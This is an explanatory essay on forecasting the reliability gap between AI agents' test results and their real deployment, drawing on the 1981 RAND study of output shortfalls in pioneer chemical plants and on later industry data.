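# Predicting the reliability gap when new AI agents move from demonstration to deployment

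## Pioneer plants, AI agents and what a reliability gap is

The reliability gap of an AI agent is the difference between its success rate in tests before release and its success rate in real use. If a supplier reports that a new agent completed 95% of its test tasks, a company that wants the agent to handle customer complaints should probably expect a lower success rate, but there is no established way to work out how much lower.

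Chemical engineers have faced a similar problem for longer. The US Department of Energy needed to know how far to trust forecasts for synthetic fuel plants, so it paid for a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The study, *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981), gathered the records of 44 chemical plants, most of which used some technology for the first time on a commercial scale. A few facts about each plant, available early in the project, accounted for most of the differences in output.

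### From demonstration to deployment

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model takes a series of actions with tools to complete a task, with little or no human direction at each step. For example, a program is an agent if it reads a customer's complaint, finds the order in a database, checks the refund policy, sends the money and closes the case, but not if it only drafts a reply. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed and surveyed people who build agents, and found agents in 26 lines of work. One agent they studied prepares requests to health insurers on behalf of clinicians, and another helps software engineers sort through incidents.

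Developers usually try an agent first on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. They may also stage a demo for customers. They then run a pilot, which is a limited trial inside one organisation, before releasing the agent for general use. Teams told Pan and colleagues that they released agents to their own employees before outsiders, because errors inside the organisation do less harm and someone is on hand to catch them.

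A demonstration is any test before real use, such as a benchmark, staged demo or pilot, whose success rate someone offers as evidence of what the agent can do. Deployment is use on real work, with real users and consequences, on cases the developer did not choose. Pilots can be hard to classify. Pan and colleagues count a pilot with real users as deployed, which suits their purpose, but a pilot on twenty hand-picked accounts is closer to a demonstration. Working conditions also differ between the two stages according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). A research prototype typically gets tidy inputs, working tools and a patient person ready to restart it, while an agent in production gets none of these.

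### Measuring the gap

Reliability is the probability that an agent completes a task of a stated kind to the user's standard on a single attempt. Two figures describe how it changes:

- reliability gap = demonstrated reliability − deployed reliability
- failure ratio = (1 − deployed reliability) ÷ (1 − demonstrated reliability)

The definition uses a ratio because a difference in success rates is misleading near 100%. An agent that scores 99% in demonstration and 95% in deployment has lost only four percentage points, but it now fails on 5 tasks in 100 instead of 1, so a manager who assigned one person to fix its failures now needs five.

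| Demonstrated | Deployed | Gap | Failures per 1,000 tasks | Failure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 4 points | 10, then 50 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 91% | 4 points | 50, then 90 | 1.8 |
| 60% | 56% | 4 points | 400, then 440 | 1.1 |

Both figures are useful. Each of the three agents causes forty extra failures per thousand tasks, so if every failure costs the same, the extra cost is also the same. But the buyer of the first agent has budgeted for only a fifth of the failures that occur.

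The ratio can also be very imprecise. If the 99% came from a test of 100 tasks, only one task failed, and the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 5%. A fivefold rise calculated from that one failure is too uncertain to rely on.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) uses "reliability" more broadly. It separates reliability from the success rate and divides it into consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure and limits on the harm that failures do. The distinction matters because two agents can each succeed on 80% of attempts and still differ in consistency. One might always complete the same 80% of tasks and always fail the rest, while the other has an 80% chance on every task. If every task is run five times, the first agent gets all five runs right on 80% of tasks, and the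 second does so on about 33%. The single-attempt rate doesn't show this difference, though a buyer could work around the first agent's failures much more easily. That rate is still the natural figure to forecast, because most benchmarks report it and because an agent usually gets only one attempt at a customer's complaint.

### What makes a comparison fair

Subtracting one success rate from another makes sense only if both were measured with the same task definition, standard of success and amount of human help.

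The size of a reliability gap depends on how the task is defined. Imagine an agent that succeeds on 98% of simple refund requests and 70% of disputed ones. In the demonstration, nine requests in ten are simple, and the agent scores 95%. In deployment, half are disputed, and it scores 84%, although it has got no worse at either kind of request. The gap is eleven points if the task is all refund requests, but zero if simple and disputed refunds are measured separately. Both results are correct, so whoever reports a gap has to define the task beforehand. A harder mix of cases is a legitimate part of the gap because the buyer will have to deal with those cases. Performance on a different job, such as rebooking flights, is not part of the gap, because a test on refunds doesn't demonstrate reliability at that job.

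Software repair shows how a mismatch in the standard of success can look like a reliability gap. SWE-bench is a benchmark of real repair jobs from public software projects, scored by automated tests. *DEMM-Bench* (2026), a paper on the evidence firms need to govern their agents, cites an experiment in which David Rein had active maintainers review 296 code changes written by AI. The maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the automated score. Nobody had deployed anything, so this large difference came from the switch from automated tests to human reviewers.

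In deployment, whether an agent has succeeded often depends on a specialist's opinion. *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark built from companies' real requirements, describes production work in which requests are loosely worded and experts in the field decide whether the result is acceptable. *AlphaEval* also reports a survey of 27 AI product companies. About a quarter had no explicit evaluation criteria, so they have no measure of deployed reliability from which to calculate a gap.

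Human help in deployment can hide a reliability gap completely. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% of deployed systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the output. If an agent working alone succeeds on 85% of tasks and a reviewer repairs two-thirds of the failures, the customer sees a 95% success rate. If the agent also scored 95% in the demonstration, but unaided, the gap appears to be zero even though ten of the points in deployment came from the reviewer's work. Help during the demonstration makes the gap look larger than it is, for instance when an engineer restarts a stuck run and counts it as a success.

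### Capability, lost reliability and cancelled projects

It is easy to confuse the reliability gap with two other things: how capable the agent is, and whether a firm keeps using it.

Capability is what an agent can do under favourable conditions. An agent that falls from 95% to 85% is more capable and better to own than one that falls from 80% to 78%, but its gap is five times as large. Buyers also cannot assume that stronger models will close the gap by themselves. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months, the newest from mid-2026, and found that accuracy rose much faster than their broader index of reliability. Their results give reason to doubt that the loss in deployment disappears as scores rise, but they do not measure that loss, because all the tests used benchmarks.

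Whether a firm keeps an agent also depends on money. Before running costs, an agent earns *pV* − (1 − *p*)*C* per task, where *p* is its reliability, *V* is the value of a completed task and *C* is the cost of a failed one. An agent with 95% reliability loses 60 cents a task if a success is worth $2 and a failure costs $50, so a sensible firm drops it. The same firm keeps an agent with only 70% reliability if a success is worth $20 and a failure costs $5, because that agent earns $12.50 a task.

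The well-known figures for failed AI projects are therefore a poor guide to reliability. Gartner (2025), a research and advisory firm, predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or weak risk controls. That is a forecast about budgets and isn't based on task success rates. The MIT Media Lab's Project NANDA found that 95% of organisations saw no business return from generative AI, according to Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025). An organisation could be in that group even if its agent completed nearly all of its tasks.

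Counts of pilots that reach production have the same limitation. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* surveyed more than 3,200 business and IT leaders, and only 25% said their organisation had moved 40% or more of its AI experiments into production. *DEMM-Bench* lists production-readiness figures of 57.3%, 24% and 11% from three sources. These figures differ so much that the sources probably measured different things.

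*Most firms ditch agentic AI projects over unclear value* (Bacudo, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 IT decision-makers for SnapLogic, in which 54% said their firms had abandoned agent projects because the value was unclear and 90% said they trusted, or would trust, the agents' output. At least 44% must therefore have said both. The survey measured trust rather than reliability, and SnapLogic has a commercial interest because it sells software for connecting agents to business systems. Still, the answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that firms mostly cancel agent projects because the agents fail at their tasks.

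If firms tend to cancel the agents that lose the most reliability, the agents still in service will have a smaller gap than a new buyer should expect.

Merrow and colleagues separated technical failure from commercial trouble in much the same way. They counted a plant as falling short when it failed to make acceptable product in the quantities its design assumed, and they excluded production lost to weak demand or a shortage of raw materials.

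### From the laboratory to a commercial plant

A process plant, such as an oil refinery, turns raw materials into a product through a linked series of chemical or physical changes. A pioneer plant is a commercial-scale process plant that uses some technology never before used commercially. Its design capacity is the output its designers planned for.

Merrow and colleagues describe how a company develops such a plant. Researchers first work out the basic process, sometimes using a process development unit, a small apparatus that tests one part of the process in batches. In the next stage, project definition, the company settles the plant's scope and layout, lists the main equipment and begins to examine sites. If technical doubts remain, it may build an integrated pilot plant, a small version that connects all or several of the key units. Pilot plants are expensive, so some firms skip them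 and go almost straight from the laboratory bench to full scale.

Engineers then turn the sketches into a detailed design, and contractors build it. In start-up, the last stage, the crew first runs the equipment with air or water, then at working temperatures and pressures, and finally with the real materials. The RAND plants averaged 25 months in research and development, 14 in project definition, 20 in engineering, 24 in construction and 7 in start-up, though the times varied enormously. A design error not caught during definition and engineering usually stays hidden until start-up, when the company has already paid for the whole plant.

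### Correlation and regression

One of the two statistical tools in the RAND analysis is correlation, a number between −1 and +1 that describes how closely two quantities follow a straight line together. A correlation of zero means there is no straight-line pattern, and −1 means one quantity falls in exact step as the other rises. Usable production records were available for 43 plants. In a sample of that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.30 in either direction to meet the usual standard, which is that chance alone would produce one that strong no more than one time in 20.

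Multiple regression fits an equation that predicts one quantity from several others, and estimates what each contributes while the others stay fixed. An invented example for agents is: deployed success (%) = 92 − 3 × (number of untried steps) − 8 if the documents are handwritten. For an agent with four untried steps, it predicts 80% success on typed documents and 72% on handwritten ones. R-squared is the share of the variation in outcomes that the equation accounts for. A value of 0 means the equation does no better than predicting the average for every case, and 1 means it fits every case exactly.

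A high R-squared means that an equation closely fits the cases used to build it. It does not prove that the predictors cause the outcome or guarantee good forecasts for new cases. With few cases and many candidate predictors, some predictors will fit by chance. The RAND team had over 400 items of information on each of its 44 plants. Merrow and colleagues warned that their exact coefficients might not hold elsewhere and suggested that firms recalibrate the models with their own records.

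### Why chemical plants might be relevant

RAND's explanation for poor performance is that doing something new creates uncertainties. Designers spot some of them and allow for them, but the rest come to light later, often in operation. This explanation does not depend on chemistry, so it could also apply to an AI agent when it first serves real customers.

Merrow and colleagues had already adapted much of their method from another field. Earlier work on American weapons programmes had used the degree of technical advance to predict the size of cost overruns. They had to make some changes because, for example, weapons projects had no full equivalent of project definition, in part because the choice of site hardly matters to them.

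Data is also scarce. Pan and colleagues note that companies usually keep the details of their production agents private. The chemical companies were no more open, and RAND got records from 34 firms only by signing nondisclosure agreements and publishing nothing that could identify a plant.

Plant performance and agent reliability are different quantities, however. A plant's performance is its output over some months as a percentage of its design capacity. An agent's reliability is the proportion of separate tasks it completes successfully, which is compared with a test result. A plant running at 70% of design capacity is therefore not equivalent to an agent that succeeds at 70% of its tasks. RAND's coefficients cannot be applied directly to agents, but the factors it counted might be, starting with the number of steps never before used commercially.

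## What the 1981 Pioneer Plants Study found about output

In an earlier phase of the work, RAND had examined ten projects for advanced energy plants. Companies had built only four, and three of those performed poorly. Synthetic fuel plants make liquid fuel from sources such as coal or shale. Companies had built too few of them for RAND to study statistically, so Merrow and colleagues collected records from chemical plants that processed similar materials and used a similar amount of new technology.

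*A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies* (Merrow, Chapel and Worthing, 1979) had found that technological innovation was one of the main sources of error in cost estimates for weapons, public works and energy plants alike. The researchers suspected that innovation also explained why finished plants produce less than their designers planned, and they tested this in the 1981 study.

### The plants and the measure of output

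The 34 participating firms included 13 chemical, 10 oil and 5 minerals companies, and together they accounted for well over half of chemical sales in the United States in 1978. They sent records on 58 plants in the United States and Canada. RAND dropped 14 plants because important data were missing, which left 44, and one of those had no usable output figures. Firms spent an average of six months and $10,000 per plant assembling the records.

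Each firm decided which plants to offer, though many sent a list and let RAND pick from it. RAND asked for plants that involved some technical change, made at least 100 million pounds of product a year, processed liquids or solids rather than only gases, were no more than 15 years old, and were not refits of existing plants. It treated these criteria as flexible, partly because it needed some conventional plants for comparison, and nine of the 43 plants with output data had no new steps. However, RAND strictly required that each plant have reliable records and that no company choose a plant solely because its cost or output had departed from the plan.

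The sample is therefore more innovative than the industry as a whole and has a larger share of plants that process solids, so its average output is not an estimate for chemical plants in general. RAND also could not see the plants that firms withheld, so a company could have left out an embarrassing failure.

RAND tried to explain a plant's average output in months 7 to 12 after start-up, as a percentage of design capacity. A plant designed to make a billion pounds a year should make 500 million in those six months, so one that makes 360 million scores 72%. RAND ignored the first six months because crews spend much of that time on ordinary repairs and adjustments. The firms had planned for start-up to last about three and a half months on average, so most expected a working plant by month 7.

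Design capacity is an imperfect benchmark. Some firms deliberately install oversized equipment, so their plants can exceed 100% of it. But every plant has to stop for maintenance, so financial plans usually assume output of 85% to 95%. Merrow and colleagues called a plant good if it reached 85% and poor if it made 50% or less.

### How much the plants produced

The 43 plants produced an average of 72% of their design capacity, and 22 of them fell short of 85%. Results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Twenty-four plants made more than 75% of design capacity, but ten made half or less, including three that made no more than a quarter. The owners later permanently lowered the official capacity of many of the worst plants, and most of these firms reported losing money on them.

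Plants with no new steps averaged 94%, while the 34 plants with at least one averaged 66%. Knowing only whether a plant had any new steps would give a buyer a much better forecast than the usual 85% to 95%. But this comparison cannot show how much of the 28-point difference comes from the new steps themselves, because plants with new steps may also be more likely to have other problems. RAND used multiple regression to separate the causes.

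### The output equation

Out of all the facts they had collected, Merrow and colleagues found four that together gave the best account of output:

output (%) = 85.77 − 9.69 × (number of new steps) + 0.33 × (percentage of heat and mass balances known from earlier plants) − 4.12 × (waste-handling difficulty, from 0 to 5) − 17.91 (if the plant handles solids)

The equation accounts for about nine-tenths of the variation in output (R-squared of 0.90). Its standard error, roughly the typical size of its misses, is 9.3 percentage points. Guessing the 72% average for every plant would typically be off by about 30 percentage points. Among the 43 plants RAND used to build it, the equation came within 5 points of the actual output for 18, within 10 for 32 and within 20 for all but one.

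A hypothetical plant makes fuel from crushed rock. Three of its steps are new, 40% of its heat and mass balances are based on data from earlier plants, and its engineers rate the waste problem at 3 out of 5.

| Term in the equation | Value for this plant | Effect on output (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | | +85.8 |
| New steps | 3 | −29.1 |
| Known balances | 40% | +13.2 |
| Waste-handling difficulty | 3 | −12.4 |
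| Handles solids | Yes | −17.9 |
| **Predicted output** | | **39.6%** |

A company that planned on 85% would get less than half the product it expected. Even if the prediction were two standard errors too low, the plant would reach only about 58%.

The constant of 85.77 is the predicted output, as a percentage of design capacity, of a plant with no new steps, no waste problem, no solids and no known balances. Such a plant would be very unusual, and the constant's similarity to the industry's usual target is a coincidence. An ideal conventional plant has all of its balances known, so the equation adds 33 points and predicts about 119% of design capacity. The real plants with no new steps averaged 94%.

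The 119% figure shows the limit of a straight-line formula. Each extra balance known adds the same amount to predicted output, however well the plant already runs, whereas the equipment limits real output. The formula can also predict negative output, such as −11% for a solids plant with six new steps, no known balances and a waste score of 5. RAND tried logarithmic and other curved formulas, but none fitted the 43 plants better. The straight line is safest near the middle of the sample, where a plant has one or two new steps, about half of its balances known and a waste score of 2. Merrow and colleagues warned that the uncertainty grows as a plant departs from those averages.

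RAND still meant firms to use the equation on plants they had not yet built. The four facts it requires are available as soon as engineers have a basic diagram of the process, long before construction. The *Pioneer Plants Study User's Manual* (Horvath, 1983) explains where to find each one and works through the calculation for a sample facility. Merrow and colleagues thought firms could use the equation to distinguish high-risk projects from low-risk ones even if the coefficients were well off.

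### Why the number of new steps matters

RAND defines a step as a unit of the plant that makes one chemical or physical change to the material. A step may contain several large pieces of equipment. It is new if it relies on equipment or a process that no commercial plant has used before. Each new step lowers predicted output by nearly ten points.

Kazi, Fortman and colleagues (2010) applied this definition in *Techno-economic comparison of process technologies for biochemical ethanol production from corn stover*, where they used the RAND equation for a proposed plant that would make ethanol from the stalks and leaves left after a corn harvest. They counted six new steps: handling the stover, treating it with acid, breaking it down into sugars with enzymes, fermenting two kinds of sugar together, running the result through a first distillation column, and burning the leftover solids for heat.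 Even this simple count calls for judgement. Distillation is an old technology, so another team might have left out the column and predicted almost ten points more output.

The number of new steps predicted output better than the share of steps that were new (correlations of −0.67 and −0.51). Merrow and colleagues' explanation is that material in a process plant flows continuously from step to step, so a serious failure in any step can stop the whole plant or one of its production lines. If proven steps rarely fail, adding more of them does not make the plant safer or riskier.

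Suppose, for illustration, that every new step has a 10% chance of a serious fault and that proven steps have almost none. A plant with two new steps then has about a 19% chance of at least one serious fault, whether it has four steps in total or ten. But the share of new steps is 50% in the four-step plant and 20% in the ten-step plant, which wrongly suggests that the larger plant is much safer.

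The share of the plant's cost that went into new technology was an even weaker predictor of output, with a correlation of −0.33. Merrow and colleagues did not find this surprising, since the cost of a step has little to do with how well it works. That share was one of the best predictors of cost overruns, which RAND analysed with a separate equation.

Some of the risk was avoidable. Firms wanted the best available technology throughout a plant, so they often introduced several new steps together when they could have tried each separately. The plants that made less than 40% of design capacity typically had four or more new steps and very few known balances.

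### Why known heat and mass balances matter

Engineers use the heat and mass balances to size every vessel, pipe and pump. If a similar commercial plant is already running, they can take the figures from its records. Otherwise they calculate them from chemical theory. If the theory is poor, the real flows will differ from the calculated ones, and the company may have bought equipment of the wrong size.

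The percentage of balances known from earlier plants had the strongest correlation with output (+0.76) of all the measures RAND tried. In the equation, knowing all of the balances rather than none raises predicted output by 33 points, as much as three or four new steps lower it.

Merrow and colleagues had expected this measure to matter, but they were surprised by how much it explained beyond the count of new steps. The count alone accounts for about 45% of the variation in output, and the two measures together account for 80%. The published figures imply a correlation between the two of only about −0.3, which is too weak to meet RAND's standard of significance, although one might expect a plant with many new steps to have few known balances.

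RAND's suggested explanation is that the balances indicate where in the plant the new steps are. If a ten-step plant has one new step and it comes last, earlier plants can supply almost all of the balances. If the new step comes first, nobody knows exactly what will flow out of it, so the engineers have to guess what all nine proven steps will receive, and far more of the balances are unknown. This explanation is plausible, but RAND could not test it because it had no direct record of where the new steps were.

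The ethanol plant had both problems. Kazi and colleagues gave it a low score for known balances because they could check only the distillation flows against a commercial plant. Most of the plant's new steps come before distillation, so any error in the flows calculated for those steps would carry into distillation.

### Waste and solids

For the waste score, company engineers rated how much trouble they had developing a way to handle the plant's waste, from 0 for none to 5 for severe. Each point on this scale lowers predicted output by about four percentage points. The rating is subjective, and the engineers gave it after the plant was built, when they may have known how well it ran. RAND later tried the same scales on projects still in development and found that engineers rarely disagreed by more than one point, so disagreement alone would not change a prediction much.

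Merrow and colleagues could not decide whether the waste score was another sign of new technology or a feature of certain processes. Scores were higher when a technology was being used for the first time in the United States or Canada. They attributed this to strict environmental rules, which can force a company to develop new waste treatment for a process that already works abroad. Scores were also higher when fewer balances were known, as expected, because waste is one of the flows the balances describe.

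RAND classed a plant as handling solids if its main raw material or main product was solid, so a refinery that produced some sulphur as a by-product did not count. The 15 solids plants averaged 49% of design capacity, compared with 84% for the 28 that handled liquids and gases. Only two of the 15 reached 85%.

Solids account for only about half of that 35-point difference. On average, earlier plants supplied 26% of the balances for solids plants and 69% for the others, which is worth about 14 points in the equation. Solids plants also had slightly more new steps and slightly worse waste problems, together worth about 5 points. The remaining 18 points or so belong to the solids themselves. (These parts add up to 37 rather than 35 because the equation does not fit the group averages exactly.)

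Merrow and colleagues strongly suspected that the cause was a lack of knowledge. Engineers understood the behaviour of solids much less well than that of liquids and gases, and had poorer instruments for measuring and controlling solids, so experience at one plant was hard to apply to the next. They also suggested that companies might change the early steps of solids plants more often, which would leave more of the later balances unknown. They could not settle the question with their data and recommended more research.

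### What did not predict output

RAND listed many more possible predictors than the four in the equation. This selection shows how strongly each correlated with output on its own. Correlations weaker than about 0.30 fall short of the usual standard.

| Plant or project characteristic | Correlation with output |
|---|---|
| Percentage of balances known from earlier plants | +0.76 |
| Number of new steps | −0.67 |
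| First commercial use of the technology in the US or Canada | −0.53 |
| Handles solids | −0.52 |
| Difficulty with handling liquids during development | −0.52 |
| New steps as a share of all steps | −0.51 |
| Difficulty with handling waste during development | −0.44 |
| Company's first experience with the technology | −0.34 |
| New integrations | −0.29 |
| Length of the project | −0.28 |
| Total number of steps | −0.26 |
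| Design capacity | +0.09 |
| Total capital cost | +0.07 |
| Year of completion | +0.02 |

The equation leaves out some facts that correlated strongly with output. Trouble with liquids, for example, correlated more strongly with output than trouble with waste did, but it added nothing significant once the other four facts were included. A company's first plant of a given type also tended to do worse, but the equation predicts output equally well without that information.

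Plant size made no difference to output, whether RAND measured size by capacity or by cost. Merrow and colleagues cautioned that this did not prove size was harmless in other plants, including the very large fuel plants the government had in mind.

The total number of steps was weakly related to output, and this relationship disappeared once RAND controlled for the four main predictors. This supports the explanation for why the number of new steps matters more than their share. If proven steps often failed, plants with more of them would have produced less, and the total would have helped predict output.

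New integrations, where a company links proven steps for the first time, added nothing to the full equation, though the correlation was in the expected direction and only just missed the cut-off. The result surprised the researchers, who had expected these links to cause at least occasional problems that nobody would notice until start-up. A sample of 43 plants could easily miss a modest effect, so the study is weak evidence that new links are safe and better evidence that they matter less than new steps.

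The year a plant was completed was also unrelated to its output, and Merrow and colleagues saw no sign that companies had lowered their expectations. They thought many firms had failed to learn from earlier plants because the firms kept poor records or never analysed them. Firms also tended to treat each bad plant as a special case. After finding the immediate cause, they would conclude that it could not happen again, which was true of that exact fault but not of problems with new technology in general.

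### Only commercial use counts as proof

RAND counts a step as new unless a commercial plant has used it, and counts a balance as known only if the data come from such a plant. A step that a company has run successfully only in a small pilot plant therefore still counts as new.

The rule makes a large difference to the ethanol plant. Kazi and colleagues had laboratory evidence that much of the process worked, because they based their yields on published experiments wherever they could. They still counted six steps as new, and those steps alone lower the predicted output by 58 points.

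The main support for the rule is that measures based on it predicted output well. RAND also looked for a direct benefit from pilot plants by asking firms about the type and size of any development facilities they had built. It found no relationship with later output. This is weak evidence against pilots, because many of the records were incomplete and some cautious companies were more likely to build a pilot when a project was unusually novel. If pilots go mainly to the hardest projects, they could improve output and still show no correlation with it. The study therefore shows that a successful pilot is no reason to stop counting a step as new, but not that pilots are useless.

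Merrow and colleagues concluded that a demonstration plant should be at least large enough to use the same size of equipment as the commercial plants that follow, and doubted that a smaller one would remove much of the risk. But the study did not separate the effect of size from the effects of other things that change in commercial use, such as running for months without a break on ordinary raw materials. The distinction matters for AI agents because software does not have to be rebuilt at a larger size. If size was the whole problem, a test of an agent could be much better evidence than a chemical pilot plant. If ordinary working conditions also contributed, a stage of work should count as proven only after a comparable agent has handled it in deployment, however well the new agent did on a benchmark.

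The rule also explains why a second plant should do much better than the first. Suppose the company with the crushed-rock plant builds an identical copy after the original has been running for some time. The copy has no new steps, and all of its balances are known. Even if the waste problem is just as bad, the equation predicts that the copy will produce 88.5% of its design capacity, compared with 39.6% for the original.

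Merrow and colleagues thought this improvement would require the company to wait until the first plant is operating, pass what it learns to the designers of the second, and avoid adding improvements that bring in new uncertainties. The company may learn little from a first plant that runs very badly. A company in a hurry might start on the second plant as soon as the design of the first is finished. By then it can better estimate the second plant's cost, but it still does not know how well either plant will run.

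## How the plant findings held up later

RAND built the 1981 output equation and measured its accuracy on the same 43 plants, so the close fit (an R-squared of 0.90) does not show that the equation would work on other plants.

### Why the original fit was probably too good

An equation overfits when it reproduces coincidences in the data as well as real patterns. For example, two plants might both run badly because of faulty welding, and both happen to handle corrosive materials. An analyst who searches a long list of facts for the best predictors may pick the handling of corrosive materials. The equation will fit those two plants better than it should, and it will underestimate how well the next plant that handles corrosive materials will run.

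Merrow and colleagues published correlations for 26 possible predictors, and there are 14,950 ways to choose four of them. If all 26 had been random numbers, the best four would have accounted for about a third of the variation among 43 plants. Chance could therefore have inflated the fit of 0.90, but it could not have produced all of it.

A standard correction gives a rough idea of the inflation:

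adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (*n* − 1) ÷ (*n* − *k* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of plants and *k* is the number of predictors. With 43 plants and four predictors, the result is 0.89, which is hardly a change, but this assumes that RAND chose those four in advance. Setting *k* to 26, as if the equation had used every candidate predictor, gives 0.74. A fair figure probably lies between the two. At 0.74, the equation's typical error would be about 15 percentage points instead of 9.3.

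The effect of new steps is more than nine times its standard error, so chance is a poor explanation for it. The waste score has the weakest support of the four predictors. Chance would produce a result as strong as the waste score's about once in 2,500 tries, so such a result is unlikely among 26 candidates but more likely among the 400 items that RAND held on each plant.

Hindsight may have biased the waste score, and no formula can correct for that. RAND asked about ten kinds of development difficulty, and for each one, plants with higher scores produced less. These plants may really have had more difficulties of every kind, but engineers at a failing plant might also remember more trouble than there was. Hindsight is less likely to affect the number of new steps, which depends on what earlier plants had used.

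The firms' choice of plants could have biased the results in either direction. If they held back their worst failures, the equation probably understates the damage that new technology does. If they offered their most memorable projects, the equation may overstate the damage.

RAND's selection rules also raised the R-squared. The researchers sought plants that differed widely, so predicted output had a standard deviation of about 28 points, compared with typical errors of 9. In a group of more similar plants, where predicted output had a standard deviation of 10 points, errors of the same size would give an R-squared of about 0.54.

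Appendix C of the 1981 RAND report describes statistical checks for violations of the regression assumptions, for predictors that overlapped too much to separate, and for single plants with undue influence on the coefficients. RAND found one plant with marginal influence on the output equation and no serious problem. But all of these checks used the original 43 plants. A better test would have removed each plant in turn, chosen the predictors again without it, and predicted its output. Better still, RAND could have made predictions for plants under construction and later compared them with the actual results. The appendix reports neither test.

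### Later work at RAND

RAND studied solids plants again five years later. Merrow (1986), in *A Quantitative Assessment of R&D Requirements for Solids Processing Technology*, traced their poor performance mainly to physical and mechanical difficulties, such as abrasion and materials handling, rather than to chemistry. Waste was a particular problem, and failures were closely correlated with incomplete knowledge of heat and mass balances. These findings agree with the 1981 results but do not independently confirm them, because Merrow led both studies.

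Hess, Merrow and Pei (1987), in *An Application of the Pioneer Plants Study Methodology*, tried the method on a proposed power station of a new type and judged the results reasonable. But they thought that using it more widely on advanced power plants would require data from four to six power projects and further statistical analysis.

No published study appears to compare RAND's predictions with actual output plant by plant. The best available substitute is analysts' re-estimate of the same effects in a larger set of projects.

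### What 1,300 later projects showed

Merrow published *The Successful Management of New Technology Projects* (2024) while he was chief executive of Independent Project Analysis (IPA), a firm that advises companies on large industrial projects. The paper draws on just under 1,300 projects with some degree of innovation, from four decades of records. About half had no new steps and were innovative only because they linked proven steps for the first time. About 4% used substantially or entirely new processes.

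Including new integrations had not improved the 1981 equation. In the IPA data, each new integration was associated with a loss of 4.7% of design capacity in months 7 to 12 and an extra half month of start-up, after controlling for new steps.

The two results are less contradictory than they look, because the 1981 correlation was also negative and narrowly missed RAND's cut-off. The 2024 estimate is imprecise. Merrow reports a significance level of 0.02, which implies a plausible range of roughly 1 to 9 points.

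Part of the loss might come through the heat and mass balances, which the 1981 equation held fixed. In the IPA data, each new integration reduced the share of known balances by 2.5 percentage points, but at the 1981 rate that would reduce output by less than one point. Merrow explains the loss by suggesting that proven steps may not suit each other. If one step stops more often than its neighbours or delivers material unevenly, the plant may need unplanned storage between steps. Companies never build a pilot plant just to test new integrations, so they discover these problems at full scale.

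The effect of new steps depends heavily on the material. The table compares the IPA results with the 1981 equation, using the average balances and waste scores from either RAND's liquid and gas plants or its solids plants.

| Material | Loss per new step, 1981 | Loss per new step, 2024 | Output with three new steps, 1981 equation | Output with three new steps, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquids and gases | 9.7 points | 2.6 points | 72% | Not reported |
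| Uniform solids | 9.7 points | Nearly 8 points | 37% | 65% |
| Mixed solids, such as raw ore or household waste | 9.7 points | Not reported | 37% | Under 50% |

The loss per new step is smaller than in 1981 wherever the two figures can be compared, by almost three-quarters for liquids and gases and by about a fifth for uniform solids.

The role of solids also looks different. RAND's equation deducts about 18 points from every solids plant, even one with no new steps. In the IPA data, a uniform-solids plant with three new steps is at 65%, and adding back nearly 8 points per step gives about 89% for one with none. This rough extrapolation suggests that solids lower performance mainly by making each new step riskier.

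Overfitting probably explains some of the fall in the estimates, because predictors selected by a search tend to look stronger than they are. But it cannot easily explain the whole fall, from 9.7 to 2.6 points, because the 1981 estimate had a standard error of only about one point. IPA's definition of a new step is broader than RAND's and includes ordinary equipment used on an unfamiliar raw material, so its average new step may be less novel. Firms may also have set lower, more realistic output targets, which would reduce the shortfall. Merrow and colleagues warned in 1981 that companies might change their output projections once they knew RAND's results.

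According to Merrow, the loss per new step more than doubles when the owner's project team starts without some of the specialists it needs. A single coefficient for new steps therefore averages over well-run and badly run projects.

IPA sells advice on these risks and invites companies to get in touch at the end of the paper, so it has a reason to exaggerate the dangers of new technology. Outsiders cannot check the estimates because the paper includes no full equation, R-squared or plant records. The estimates for new steps do not look exaggerated, since they are smaller than RAND's. The result on integrations deserves more suspicion because it implies that many companies with no new steps also need advice.

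Pilot plants look somewhat more useful in the IPA data than they did in 1981, when RAND found no relationship between pilots and later output. Pilots that included the whole process supplied the essential design data 70% of the time, compared with 40% for smaller units that tested only part of it. But these percentages measure whether engineers got their data, and a plant can still run badly after that.

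New technology is only one cause of poor output. In *Oil and Gas Industry Megaprojects*, Merrow judged 78% of very large oil and gas projects unsuccessful. Of those, 64% had serious and lasting production problems in their first two years. He blamed poor coordination between departments, which made the projects more sensitive to weak preparation and changes of leadership.

In an earlier IPA analysis of offshore projects, most of those costing $300 million to $600 million succeeded, but only about half of those above $1 billion did. Success included meeting promises on cost and schedule, so the result does not directly contradict RAND's finding that size made no difference to output. Still, that finding may not apply to projects much larger than RAND's, which cost an average of $175 million in 1980 dollars.

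### The first cellulosic ethanol plants

Cellulosic ethanol is fuel made from the inedible parts of plants, such as corn stalks. Kazi and colleagues applied the RAND method to it in 2010, before anyone had produced it commercially, so their study was a forecast. Their published results focus on cost, but the RAND equation also gives a rough estimate of the output they should have expected. With six new steps, a solid raw material, 10% of balances known and an average waste score, it predicts about 5% of design capacity. The values for balances and waste are assumptions, and other reasonable choices give results from below zero to about 16%.

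The first American plants did produce very little. *Cellulosic Ethanol Falls A Few Billion Gallons Short* (Rapier, 2016) lists four that were supposed to be running at the start of 2015, with a combined capacity of 60 million gallons a year. They made 2.2 million gallons that year, just under 4% of capacity. Late start-up accounts for some of the shortfall. The ethanol company POET and its partner DSM had announced the start-up of their 25-million-gallon plant in September 2014, but the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) dates its first production to the last quarter of 2015. Without that plant, the figure is about 6%.

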